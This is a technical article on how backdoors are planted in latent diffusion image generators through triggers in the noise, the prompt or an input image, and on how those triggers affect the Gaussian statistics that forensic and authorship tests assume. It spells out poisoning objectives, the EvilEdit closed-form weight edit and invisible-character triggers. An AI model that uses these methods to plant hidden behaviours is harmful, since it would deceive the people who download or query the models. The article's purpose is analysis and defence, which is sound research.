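# Backdoors in latent diffusion models and the statistical tests that assume clean outputs

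## What is Gaussian about a clean latent diffusion model?

A latent diffusion model is an image generator that starts with an array of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, or normal distribution). It removes noise from the array over a few dozen steps, following a text prompt, and then converts the result into pixels. "Latent" refers to the compressed space in which the noise is removed. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design, and Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of downloadable image generators, follows it.

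A latent diffusion model starts every image from random numbers drawn from a known distribution, so statistics can settle some questions about where an image came from. For example, *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) derives these numbers from the identity of the image's author, who can later regenerate the image and show how improbable a chance match would be. Such arguments assume that the model's outputs have predictable statistics, which a backdoor can disrupt. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour, added by training or by editing the model's weights, that appears only when a trigger is present. The *trigger* is a pattern in the noise, the prompt or an input image, and the *target* is the output, or kind of output, that the attacker wants the trigger to produce. Judging how much a backdoor changes the statistics requires a clean model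 for comparison, and a clean model's statistics are less Gaussian than they are usually said to be.

### From a seed to an image

Suppose a user asks Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a red kite in a clear blue sky" and picks the seed 42. The seed is an integer that sets the state of a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the starting noise. In the configuration that Lee and colleagues used, this noise consists of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. The same seed always gives the same noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into another array of numbers, the embedding, which guides the denoising. Denoising turns the 16,384 numbers into a latent, a compressed representation of a picture of a kite. A decoder network expands the latent into 512 × 512 pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, whose other half, the encoder, turns pixels into latents.

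Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder first and the denoising network afterwards, on the autoencoder's latents. Training the denoiser means spoiling clean latents by a known amount. If $x_0$ is a clean latent, the spoiled version at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows. Early on, $x_t$ is mostly picture. By the last step, $T$, it is almost all noise. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$, the step number and the prompt; $\epsilon_\theta$ denotes its prediction.

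Generation goes the other way, from pure noise $x_T$ down to $x_0$. Some samplers add a little new randomness at each step. The one that matters here, DDIM (short for denoising diffusion implicit models), adds none, so the seed, the prompt and the settings fix the image. Each DDIM step estimates the clean latent and then puts back slightly less noise than there was before:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta .$$

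This example uses a step from $\bar\alpha_t = 0.36$ to $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.64$, much coarser than a real sampler's. If a coordinate is 1.0 and the network predicts noise of 0.5, the clean estimate is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1.0, and the new value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. A real run repeats this perhaps fifty times on all 16,384 coordinates, with a new prediction each time.

### Three different distributions

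People often say that the latents of these models "are Gaussian". The claim can refer to the starting noise, the autoencoder, or the images that one prompt produces, and it is much more accurate for some of these than for others.

The starting noise is Gaussian by construction. The software draws each coordinate independently from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network's weights don't affect the draw. Any two starting noises from different seeds are therefore about equally far apart. Their mean squared difference per coordinate is about 2, and with 16,384 coordinates it is very rarely more than about 0.07 away from 2.

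Training only weakly pushes the autoencoder's latents toward a Gaussian distribution. Rombach and colleagues added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, to keep the latents close to a standard normal prior. When the encoder assigns a coordinate the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2)$. They wanted faithful reconstructions, so they gave the penalty a weight of about one in a million. A coordinate with mean 5 and variance 1 has a penalty of 12.5 before weighting and 0.0000125 after it. They used the penalty only to keep the latents from growing arbitrarily large. In a variant of the autoencoder, they replaced the Gaussian prior with a codebook of allowed values.

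Every latent was then divided by a single standard deviation, estimated for the whole latent array from the first batch of training data. This sets the overall spread to about 1, which makes the latents look closer to standard normal than they are. Dividing by one number cannot change the shape of a distribution, remove correlations between coordinates, or make the distributions of the four latent channels match. For a newer autoencoder with sixteen channels, a settings file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, lists a separate mean and standard deviation for each channel. The means run from −1.6 to 1.9 and the standard deviations from 2.0 to 4.8. These values would be unnecessary if the raw latents were standard normal.

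A stronger pull towards the prior might not be an improvement. In *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders*, Skorokhodov, Girish and colleagues (2025) found that the latents of modern autoencoders carry too much high-frequency content, fine-grained variation that makes them harder for a diffusion model to learn. The usual KL penalty does not fix this, and they report that it can make the problem worse. This may be because independent Gaussian coordinates have as much energy in fine detail as in broad shapes.

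The latents that the model generates for *one prompt* have a third distribution, and an argument about chance matches needs this one. Even a perfect autoencoder would not determine it. Suppose some coordinate is exactly standard normal over all prompts together. Each prompt could still have its own average for that coordinate, with those averages normally distributed around zero with variance ½, and the images for each prompt normally distributed around that prompt's average with variance ½. The coordinate would then be standard normal overall but not for any single prompt. In the kite example, most of the image is blue sky whatever the seed, so the coordinates that encode the top corners will tend to land in the same region.

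Lee and colleagues use the same shorthand when they write that latent diffusion models produce multivariate Gaussian objects "by design", but they also measure the outputs for individual prompts.

### Light tails and how to measure them

What they measure is not whether the latents are Gaussian but something weaker, namely how fast the probability of extreme values falls off. A random quantity $X$ is *sub-Gaussian* if its tails fall at least as fast as those of some Gaussian, which means that for some constant $K$

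$$P(|X| \ge t) \le 2\,e^{-t^2/K^2} \quad\text{for every } t \ge 0 .$$

A quantity is *sub-exponential* if the same bound holds with $t/K$ in the exponent in place of $t^2/K^2$. Every sub-Gaussian quantity is sub-exponential, but the reverse is not true. Both notions come up because a score that compares two latents multiplies their coordinates, and the product of two sub-Gaussian quantities is in general only sub-exponential.

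The difference between these distributions is small near the centre and very large further out. The table gives the probability that a value is more than 2, 4 or 6 away from zero for a standard normal, a two-sided exponential with the same standard deviation, and a power law with tail $1/t^3$, which is neither sub-Gaussian nor sub-exponential.

| Distribution | Beyond 2 | Beyond 4 | Beyond 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
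| Standard normal | 1 in 22 | 1 in 15,800 | 1 in 507 million |
| Two-sided exponential | 1 in 17 | 1 in 286 | 1 in 4,840 |
| Power law | 1 in 8 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 216 |

The *ψ₂ norm* (psi-2) measures the size of a random variable's sub-Gaussian tail. For a variable $X$, it is the smallest $K$ for which the average of $e^{X^2/K^2}$ is at most 2. If $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, that average is $(1 - 2\sigma^2/K^2)^{-1/2}$, and setting it to 2 gives $K = \sigma\sqrt{8/3}$, or about 1.63σ. A standard normal therefore has a ψ₂ norm of about 1.63. Multiplying any variable by ten multiplies its norm by ten.

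A finite sub-Gaussian norm is a weak condition. Any random variable whose absolute value never exceeds some bound $M$ is sub-Gaussian, with a norm of at most about 1.2$M$, and Lee and colleagues expect latent coordinates to be bounded in most autoencoders. The more useful questions are therefore how large the norm is and whether a sample is large enough to estimate it accurately.

### Measurements on clean models

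Lee and colleagues generated 8,192 latents from independent starting noises for each randomly chosen prompt. They computed the ψ₂ norm on larger and larger subsets to see whether it settled, since a heavy tail would keep pushing the estimate up as rarer and larger values entered the sample. They estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, recomputing the norm on 100 random resamples of whole latents. For one representative prompt on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the estimate climbed, levelled off at about 12.1 after some 5,000 generations and ended at 12.17, with a 95% interval from 10.84 to 12.49. Across prompts, the final estimates ranged from 9.4 to 17.5 on this model and from 11.9 to 14.2 on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model in the same family.

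Those numbers are six to eleven times the standard normal's value of 1.63, but most of the difference seems to come from the units.

The documentation of Hugging Face's *AutoencoderKL*, a standard software version of the autoencoder, gives a default scaling factor of 0.18215, which Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses. The software multiplies latents by this factor before they enter the diffusion model and divides by it before decoding. The documentation describes the factor as the standard deviation of the latents, but given the formula it must be the reciprocal, so raw latents should have a standard deviation of about 1 / 0.18215 = 5.49. For SDXL, a copy of the autoencoder's settings on Hugging Face lists a factor of 0.13025. If Lee and colleagues took their latents after the division, those latents should be compared with a Gaussian that has the raw latents' larger standard deviation.

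| Model | Scaling factor | Implied standard deviation | ψ₂ of a Gaussian with that spread | Measured ψ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.18215 | 5.49 | 9.0 | 9.4–17.5 |
| SDXL | 0.13025 | 7.68 | 12.5 | 11.9–14.2 |

The prediction falls inside the measured range for SDXL. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 it falls just below that range, leaving a factor of 1.05 to 1.95 unexplained.

Lee and colleagues do not state which scale they used, but another of their experiments also suggests that the latents were unscaled. They generated 30 latents for each of 30 prompts and divided the distance between each pair of latents by the distance between their starting noises. The ratio averaged 4.27. Latents with a spread of about 1 would have given a ratio of about 1 or less, so these were almost certainly unscaled. The ratio is also consistent with the latents for one prompt covering only part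 of a wider distribution. If the model was Stable Diffusion 2.1, the variance among images for one prompt was roughly 60% of the nominal overall variance (4.27² against 5.49²), and the rest would come from differences between prompts. This estimate is rough and assumes that generated latents have about the same overall spread as the training data.

The ψ₂ norm alone doesn't show what causes the remaining factor of up to 1.95. A norm of 17.5 could come from a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10.7, a narrower distribution centred away from zero, or a distribution with the nominal spread and heavier tails. Only the last of these would be a problem for extrapolating to very rare events. Reporting the mean and standard deviation for each prompt alongside the norm would distinguish the three.

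The levelling-off is decent evidence about outputs common enough to appear in 8,192 generations, but no evidence about much rarer ones. A type of image that turns up once in 100,000 generations has a 92% chance of being absent from a sample of this size, in which case the curve would look just as flat. Lee and colleagues concede that, in general, finite samples cannot rule out heavy tails that do not appear in them.

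They also checked whether the coordinates of a latent vary independently. For each of 100 prompts, they generated 100 latents and computed the correlation between every pair of coordinates. At least 80% of the correlations on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 84% on SDXL, were smaller than 0.1 in magnitude, and the larger ones were concentrated among neighbouring positions. They compare these correlations with the average magnitude that sampling noise alone produces with 100 latents, about 0.08, and conclude that dependence is mostly weak and local.

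The reported shares are higher than independent coordinates would give. With 100 samples, the correlation between two independent coordinates has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so only about 68% of such correlations should be below 0.1 in magnitude. Real correlations would normally lower that share. The estimate may have used more than 100 latents, or the coordinates may be far enough from Gaussian that their sample correlations cluster near zero. Either way, the 80% figure is hard to interpret as it stands.

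Another reason not to rely on weak dependence is that tiny correlations add up across the roughly 134 million pairs of coordinates in a 16,384-coordinate latent. If the average correlation were just 0.01, far too small to detect in any one pair with 100 samples, the variance of the mean coordinate would be about 165 times what it would be if the coordinates were independent. Lee and colleagues' basic argument does not assume weak dependence, though a sharper version of it does.

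### Noise recovered from an image

So far the starting noise itself has been safely Gaussian. Somebody who has only the finished image does not have the starting noise, however, and must estimate it by running the generation backwards. This is noise recovery; papers call it inversion. The encoder turns the pixels into a latent, and then each DDIM step has to be undone. Undoing a step means working out the clean estimate from the less noisy value and then spoiling it again, up to the higher noise level:

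$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_{t-1} - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}, \qquad x_t = \hat x_0\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t} + \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} .$$

In the one-coordinate example, where the value went from 1.0 to 1.1, the clean estimate is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 1.0, and the recovered value is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0, which is correct. But the 0.5 was the network's prediction at $x_t$, the value the calculation is meant to find. The standard workaround is to evaluate the network at $x_{t-1}$ and assume that the prediction is nearly the same. If that prediction is 0.6, the recovered value is 1.035, and the error carries into the next step.

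*There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) examined these errors in seven diffusion models, some of which work on latents and some directly on pixels. It generated images from known noise, recovered the noise and compared the two. It measured structure by averaging the magnitudes of the 20 strongest correlations within 8×8 patches. This average was 0.036 for true Gaussian noise at SDXL's size, 0.155 for noise recovered from SDXL images and 0.637 for the image latents themselves. Recovered noise keeps some of the image's structure, but how much depends heavily on the model. A latent model trained on faces scored 0.045, hardly different from pure noise, while the pixel-based DeepFloyd IF scored 0.498.

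The imprint is strongest in smooth parts of the picture, such as sky, sea or bare walls. True noise would have a standard deviation of 1.0 in both smooth and textured regions, but the noise recovered in SDXL had 0.87 in smooth regions and 0.96 in textured ones. In the other six models, the standard deviation in smooth regions was even lower, between 0.34 and 0.53.

To find out where the error arises, Staniszewski and colleagues tested each of 50 recovery steps separately on 4,000 images. They started every step from the exact stored value so that errors from earlier steps could not carry over. In smooth regions, most of the error came from the first 10% of the steps, which are closest to the finished image. There the network's predictions varied much less than they had during generation.

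Their remedy is to skip those steps. They use the forward formula to add fresh random noise to the latent, up to the level of the second step out of 50, and run the recovery from there. With SDXL, this lowered the correlation measure from 0.16 to 0.09 (in a slightly different experiment, where true noise scored 0.08) but raised the average image reconstruction error from 0.03 to 0.04. That tradeoff is good for image editing, the intended use, but less clearly so for forensics. The repaired noise looks more Gaussian partly because some of it is new Gaussian noise, not because the procedure has recovered more of the original, so noise can look Gaussian without having been recovered accurately.

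For the picture of the kite, ordinary noise recovery will give an array that is too flat where there was sky, even without tampering. A test that compares recovered noise with a textbook Gaussian is therefore liable to flag clean images for their plain backgrounds. The fair comparison is with noise recovered by the same procedure from clean images, preferably ones with similar content.

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) had the same kind of problem in *The Stable Signature* with a watermark, a hidden string of bits that identifies the model behind an image. Their test assumed that the bits read from an unmarked image would behave like independent fair coin flips. In practice the bits were correlated and highly biased, which would have made the computed false-positive rates wrong. They corrected the output of the network that reads the bits with a whitening transformation, a linear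 map that removes the bias and the correlations, before using the coin-flip formula.

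## How is a backdoor put into a diffusion model?

A clean denoiser learns one rule for predicting noise, and a backdoor adds a second rule for inputs that contain a trigger. The attacker can put the trigger in the starting noise, the prompt or an input image, and this choice largely determines who can activate the backdoor and which statistics it changes. A trigger in the noise shifts the mean of the starting noise and, in some attacks, also changes its variance, while a trigger in the prompt changes the generated images but not the starting noise.

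Papers on these attacks usually report the attack's success and the quality of images made without the trigger. They measure success as either the share of triggered generations that show the target or the mean squared error between the output and a fixed target image. They usually measure quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features of generated images with features of real ones. A lower FID is better. FID is calculated over thousands of images, so a good score is weak evidence about any single prompt.

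### Triggers in the starting noise

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced BadDiffusion, an attack on models that denoise pixels directly. In its main illustration, a face generator produces ordinary faces from ordinary noise, but always produces the same picture of a cat if someone adds a drawing of a pair of glasses to the noise. The attacker has to control the training, or at least a round of further training on a downloaded model, but does not change the sampling software. Whoever activates the backdoor has to control the starting noise.

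Normal training spoils an image by shrinking it towards zero and adding noise. BadDiffusion mixes in poisoned examples, in which the target shrinks towards the trigger instead. If $y$ is the target and $r$ the trigger, a poisoned example at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right) r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The weights on $y$ and $r$ add up to 1, so the mean moves in a straight line from the target to the trigger as $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0. At the last step, the example is the trigger plus standard Gaussian noise, which is the input an attacker uses to activate the backdoor.

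The table shows how the mean of a single pixel changes when its target value is −1 and its trigger value is 1, and compares it with the mean of a clean example that also starts at −1.

| $\bar\alpha_t$ | Clean mean | Poisoned mean | Standard deviation (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.36 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

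Subtracting the trigger from both sides of the formula gives

$$x_t - r = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(y-r) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

which is the ordinary spoiling formula applied to the difference between target and trigger. The poisoned process is a clean process whose origin has moved from zero to $r$.

The sampler doesn't account for the move, so the network's noise prediction has to compensate. Suppose the pixel is at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.36$ and its noise was 0.5, which puts it at −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A DDIM step to 0.64 should take it to −0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. If the network correctly predicts 0.5, the clean estimate is (0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = −0.33, and the new value is 0.8 × (−0.33) + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03 rather than −0.3. To reach −0.3, the network has to predict 1.21, which is 0.71 more than the true noise. This excess is proportional to the trigger, and with many small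 steps it approaches $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,r$, here 0.8. The backdoor is therefore this trigger-shaped error in the noise prediction, which makes the sampler remove the trigger gradually, as if it were noise.

BadDiffusion does not use quite this excess. Chou and colleagues designed it for DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models), an older sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. DDPM also removes about twice as much of the predicted noise per step, so half the excess has the same effect. The training error to minimise is

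$$\begin{aligned}\text{clean examples:}\quad & \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2 \\ \text{poisoned examples:}\quad & \|\epsilon + k_t r - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2, \qquad k_t = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}},\end{aligned}$$

where $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is close to 1 when steps are small, so that $k_t$ is close to half of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The paper writes $k_t$ in a longer but equal form. In one line it also gives the trigger the weight $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ instead of $1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which does not fit the rest of its derivation.

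One network can learn both rules because clean and triggered inputs hardly overlap. In the main experiments on 32 × 32 images, the triggers cover a 14 × 14 square of the starting noise, which is 588 numbers across the three colour channels. A shift of 0.5 in all of them moves their average by about 12 of its own standard deviations, whereas the same shift in a single number is only half a standard deviation, too little for any network to detect reliably. Ordinary noise therefore almost never sets off such a backdoor, and somebody who samples with ordinary seeds, however often, should not expect to see the target.

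A representative experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a stop sign as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, the mean squared error between triggered outputs and the hat was 0.0043, compared with 0.241 for the clean model. Chou and colleagues consider a 5% poisoning rate sufficient in most settings, but at that rate the error in this experiment was still 0.080. The structural similarity at 5%, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1, was 0.65. Both results are about what we would expect if two-thirds of the outputs reproduced the hat and the rest looked nothing like it. Since they are averages over three training runs, the backdoor may instead have worked in two runs and failed in the third.

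The effect on clean images is harder to judge. At the 10% poisoning rate, FID improved from 14.83 to 7.57, but the backdoored model had also had 50 extra passes through the training data, so it should be compared with a clean model given the same extra training. The paper reports an FID of about 28.59 for that clean model and also says this is better than the original model's FID. These statements can't both be right, because a lower FID is better. The trigger also affected clean-image quality. With a plain grey square instead of the stop sign and 90% poisoning, FID rose to about 19 for the hat target and above 40 for three of the other four targets.

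### Blended noise and a different sampler

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, mixed the trigger into the noise instead of adding it on top. If $\delta$ is the trigger image and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, their poisoned examples are

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big((1-\gamma)\,\delta + \gamma\,\epsilon\big).$$

Most of the experiments use $\gamma = 0.6$. A pixel with a trigger value of 1 then starts from a Gaussian with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.6, compared with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in BadDiffusion. The starting noise is still Gaussian, but it has the wrong mean and spread. The smaller mean and standard deviation keep the input roughly within the range of values the model normally handles.

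TrojDiff also differs from BadDiffusion in correcting for the trigger during sampling. Its network learns to predict the plain noise $\epsilon$ for both kinds of example, and a special sampling procedure accounts for the shifted mean and smaller spread. The attacker therefore has to control both the training and the sampler used to activate the backdoor, which is a stronger requirement than BadDiffusion's. Ordinary users can keep their usual sampler and will get ordinary images.

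In return, the attack allows a wider range of targets. Chen and colleagues used a picture of Hello Kitty as the trigger and trained CIFAR-10 models to produce a class of image from the training data (horses), a class from outside it (handwritten eights) or one fixed picture (Mickey Mouse).

| Target | Result with trigger | FID without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 90.1% classified as horses | 4.74 |
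| Handwritten eights | 99.3% classified as eights | 4.78 |
| One fixed picture | Mean squared error 0.00001 | 4.59 |

A clean model given the same amount of further training had an FID of 4.60, so the backdoor reduced image quality only slightly. The classifier recognised generated horses as often as it recognised horses in real test photographs (90.0%).

When the target is a class, such as horses or eights, the attack needs some randomness in the trigger region so that different noise leads to different images of that class. In one variant, the trigger is a white square in the corner, and Chen and colleagues normally left 10% noise inside it. When they removed that noise, the share of generated eights that fell within the range of real ones dropped from 75.3% to 40.1%, and an abnormal grey patch appeared in the corner of the images. A trigger that is too faint also weakens the attack. At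 $\gamma = 0.9$, where triggered noise looks much more like clean noise, only 83.4% of outputs passed as horses. This makes it harder to hide the trigger by making it fainter, although later attacks design triggers to look like ordinary noise.

### Other samplers and latent models

The factor of two between DDPM and DDIM has practical consequences, because noise recovery and proofs of authorship depend on a sampler that adds no randomness. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, derived the correction for both kinds of sampler. They start from a general poisoned process,

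$$x_t = a(t)\,y + \rho(t)\,r + b(t)\,\epsilon ,$$

where $a(t)$ and $b(t)$ are the clean model's own schedules for shrinking the image and adding noise, and $\rho(t)$ brings in the trigger. BadDiffusion is the case $\rho(t) = 1 - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. TrojDiff does not quite fit, because it gives triggered inputs less noise than clean ones. The training target is again the true noise plus a multiple of the trigger, and that multiple contains a factor $1/(1+\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is 1 for samplers such as DDPM and 0 for deterministic ones such as DDIM. A deterministic sampler therefore needs twice the correction, as in the one-pixel example.

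With a stop sign as both trigger and target and 10% poisoning, BadDiffusion's error was 0.0095 under DDPM but 0.128 under DDIM, hardly better than the clean model's 0.148. VillanDiffusion, with the deterministic correction and twice as many passes through the data, reduced the DDIM error to 0.025, and to 0.0007 at 20% poisoning. The paper's appendix and the algebra both indicate that BadDiffusion works poorly when DDIM is deterministic, although one passage in the paper mistakenly states the opposite.

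These were all pixel models. Chou and colleagues also attacked a latent diffusion model of faces through its starting noise, but it was much more resistant than the pixel models. The table gives the errors and FID scores for one deterministic sampler.

| Poisoned share | Glasses → cat: error | Glasses → cat: FID | Stop sign → hat: error | Stop sign → hat: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.384 | 23.35 | 0.251 | 23.35 |
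| 50% | 0.383 | 18.76 | 0.251 | 23.19 |
| 70% | 0.372 | 24.03 | 0.001 | 24.20 |
| 90% | 0.0003 | 23.01 | 0.0002 | 22.49 |

The backdoor is absent at 50% poisoning and nearly perfect at 90%, with a sharp transition in between. In a pixel-space model trained on the same kind of faces, 20% poisoning was enough to reduce the error for the cat to 0.003, though FID rose from 13.93 to 20.67. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute this gap to the latent space. An attacker could not poison 70% or more of someone else's training data unnoticed, so the published evidence on latent models supports treating noise triggers mainly as a threat from whoever trains the model.

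### Triggers in the prompt

A trigger in the prompt works without access to the starting noise, so anyone who can enter a prompt can activate the backdoor, including through a hosted service. The starting noise still comes from the usual generator and remains exactly standard normal, so a test of that noise will pass even while the backdoor is active.

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, built three such backdoors into Stable Diffusion 1.4 under the name BadT2I. Their default trigger was a zero-width space, an invisible character that the text encoder still processes. A user could paste it in with a copied prompt without noticing.

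The simplest of the three puts a fixed patch in the top left corner of every triggered image. Its poisoned examples are pictures with the patch already in place, paired with captions that contain the trigger, and the network learns to denoise them in the normal way. The other two backdoors replace one object with another or impose a style, and they need no altered pictures. Zhai and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the clean network, $\hat\epsilon$, and trained the backdoored one to imitate it under a different prompt:

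$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \text{triggered prompt}) - \hat\epsilon(x_t, t, \text{target prompt})\right\|^2 .$$

If the triggered prompt mentions a dog, the target prompt mentions a cat in the same setting. A deterministic sampler uses nothing from the network except its noise predictions, so if the imitation were perfect, the triggered dog prompt would give exactly the image that the clean model makes for the cat prompt from the same seed. The outputs would be as varied as a clean model's, with only the subject wrong. In all three attacks, a second term keeps the network's predictions for ordinary prompts close to those of the frozen copy.

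Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether each attack had worked. The clean model's FID was 12.97.

| Target | Variants | Success with trigger | FID without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Three different pictures | 88.5–98.8% | 13.00–13.44 |
| Object | Dog to cat, motorbike to bicycle | 65.8–73.0% | 12.75–12.95 |
| Style | Black-and-white photo, watercolour, oil painting | 60.1–75.7% | 13.16–13.25 |

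Clean quality hardly changed. The patch was the most reliable target and the only one that fixes part of the output. It covers 128 × 128 of the image's 512 × 512 pixels, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 of the latent's 16,384 coordinates. The object backdoor generalised beyond its training captions, turning a puppy into a kitten although the word "puppy" had not appeared in training. This suggests the network had learned to change the concept, not just swap words.

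Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, although their paper's title mentions data poisoning. Someone who could only contribute pictures and captions could not add the term that protects ordinary prompts. When Zhai and colleagues left that term out of the patch attack, clean images got worse and the model reproduced the patch less accurately.

The backdoor also survived 10,000 more steps of training on ordinary data. Triggered images still contained a recognisable version of the patch, with a mean squared error of 0.068. Training on normal images with the trigger at the start of some captions removed the backdoor quickly, but this requires knowing the trigger and its position.

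#### When the trigger leaks into ordinary prompts

A prompt trigger works precisely only if the text encoder gives clearly different embeddings to prompts with and without the trigger. Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger and found that parts of it were enough to make the patch appear. They fixed this by adding prompts with incomplete or misplaced triggers to the part of training that preserves normal behaviour.

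The text version of VillanDiffusion makes Stable Diffusion produce one fixed picture whenever the prompt contains the trigger. Because the trigger reaches the network through the prompt, the attack can use the usual training objective and doesn't need the shifted process. Chou and colleagues tried several trigger words on a small set of captioned Pokémon pictures, with a picture of a hacker as the target. They counted an output as a match if its error was below a threshold.

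| Trigger word | Matches with trigger | Matches without trigger | FID without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spying" | 100% | 18% | 64 |
| "anonymous" | 88% | 78% | 184 |

Adding "anonymous" to these captions barely changed their embeddings, and the text encoder was frozen, so the model could not tell the two kinds of caption apart. It produced the hacker for most of them. A generous threshold may explain some of the 18% for "spying", but a rate of 78% means the backdoor failed, and anyone who tried a few ordinary prompts would notice.

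#### Altering the text encoder or the attention weights

The attacker can also tamper with the text encoder instead of the denoiser, as *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) does. When a prompt contains the trigger, such as a non-Latin letter that looks like a Latin one, the altered encoder outputs the embedding of a prompt that the attacker has chosen. The denoiser then generates an image from that embedding as usual, and inspecting its weights would reveal no tampering.

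Attacking only the encoder limits the choice of target. Zhai and colleagues object that such an attack does not affect the diffusion process and has only a limited ability to alter images. The attacker can produce any subject or style that the clean denoiser would generate from some embedding, but making an exact patch appear in an exact place is much harder. The limitation is useful for statistical checks, because the clean denoiser could also produce every triggered output from a different embedding.

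An attacker can also insert a backdoor with less training through personalisation, a common way of teaching a model a new word, such as the name of a user's dog, from a handful of photographs. The attacker can supply photographs of one thing for a phrase that names another, then distribute the result as an ordinary add-on. The lightest form of personalisation trains only an embedding for the new word and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The backdoor's target is then usually a particular object or person.

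EvilEdit, an attack from 2024, needs neither pictures nor training. It edits the model's cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. Each layer multiplies the embedding $c$ of every word by fixed matrices, and the results determine where in the image the word has an effect and what that effect is. For one such matrix $W$, the attacker wants a new matrix $W'$ that treats the trigger's embedding $c_{\text{trig}}$ as $W$ treated the target's embedding $c_{\text{targ}}$, while staying close to $W$ overall. In its basic form, this means minimising

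$$\|W' c_{\text{trig}} - W c_{\text{targ}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W' - W\|^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of changing the matrix. The problem has an exact solution:

$$W' = W + \frac{W\,(c_{\text{targ}} - c_{\text{trig}})\,c_{\text{trig}}^{\top}}{\lambda + \|c_{\text{trig}}\|^2} .$$

The formula also shows how the edit affects other words. If all embeddings have length 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the edit moves the trigger's output 1 / 1.1, or 91%, of the way to the target's. Any other word's output shifts by the difference between the target's output and the trigger's, multiplied by the word's inner product with the trigger and divided by 1.1. A word with an inner product of 0.2 shifts by 18% of that difference, and a near-synonym with 0.9 shifts by 82%. An unusual trigger therefore changes other words' outputs less, much as in the experiments with captions. EvilEdit also protects a list of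 chosen words by adding terms that hold their outputs in place.

The attacker needs only write access to the weights, so anyone who re-uploads a popular model could insert a backdoor. The most natural target is something a prompt can describe. BadBlocks, a later attack, retrains only selected blocks of the denoiser, which puts it between this kind of editing and full training.

### Triggers in an input image or an internal representation

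Some diffusion model tasks take an image as input. In inpainting, for example, the user supplies a damaged image and the model fills in the missing parts. The input image can contain the trigger, so someone can activate the backdoor without changing the noise or the prompt.

BadDiffusion covers this case with almost no extra work. In its poisoned training examples, $r$ is an ordinary image with the trigger pasted over part of it, so the network is also trained on the trigger surrounded by normal picture content. Chou and colleagues tested a backdoored model on images they had damaged by adding noise, drawing lines or cutting out boxes. The model repaired images that lacked the trigger, a stop sign, and produced the attacker's target when the sign was present. They reported similar results for VillanDiffusion with several deterministic samplers. The attacker has to control the training and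 get the trigger into a picture that somebody will submit. The target in these tests was a fixed image.

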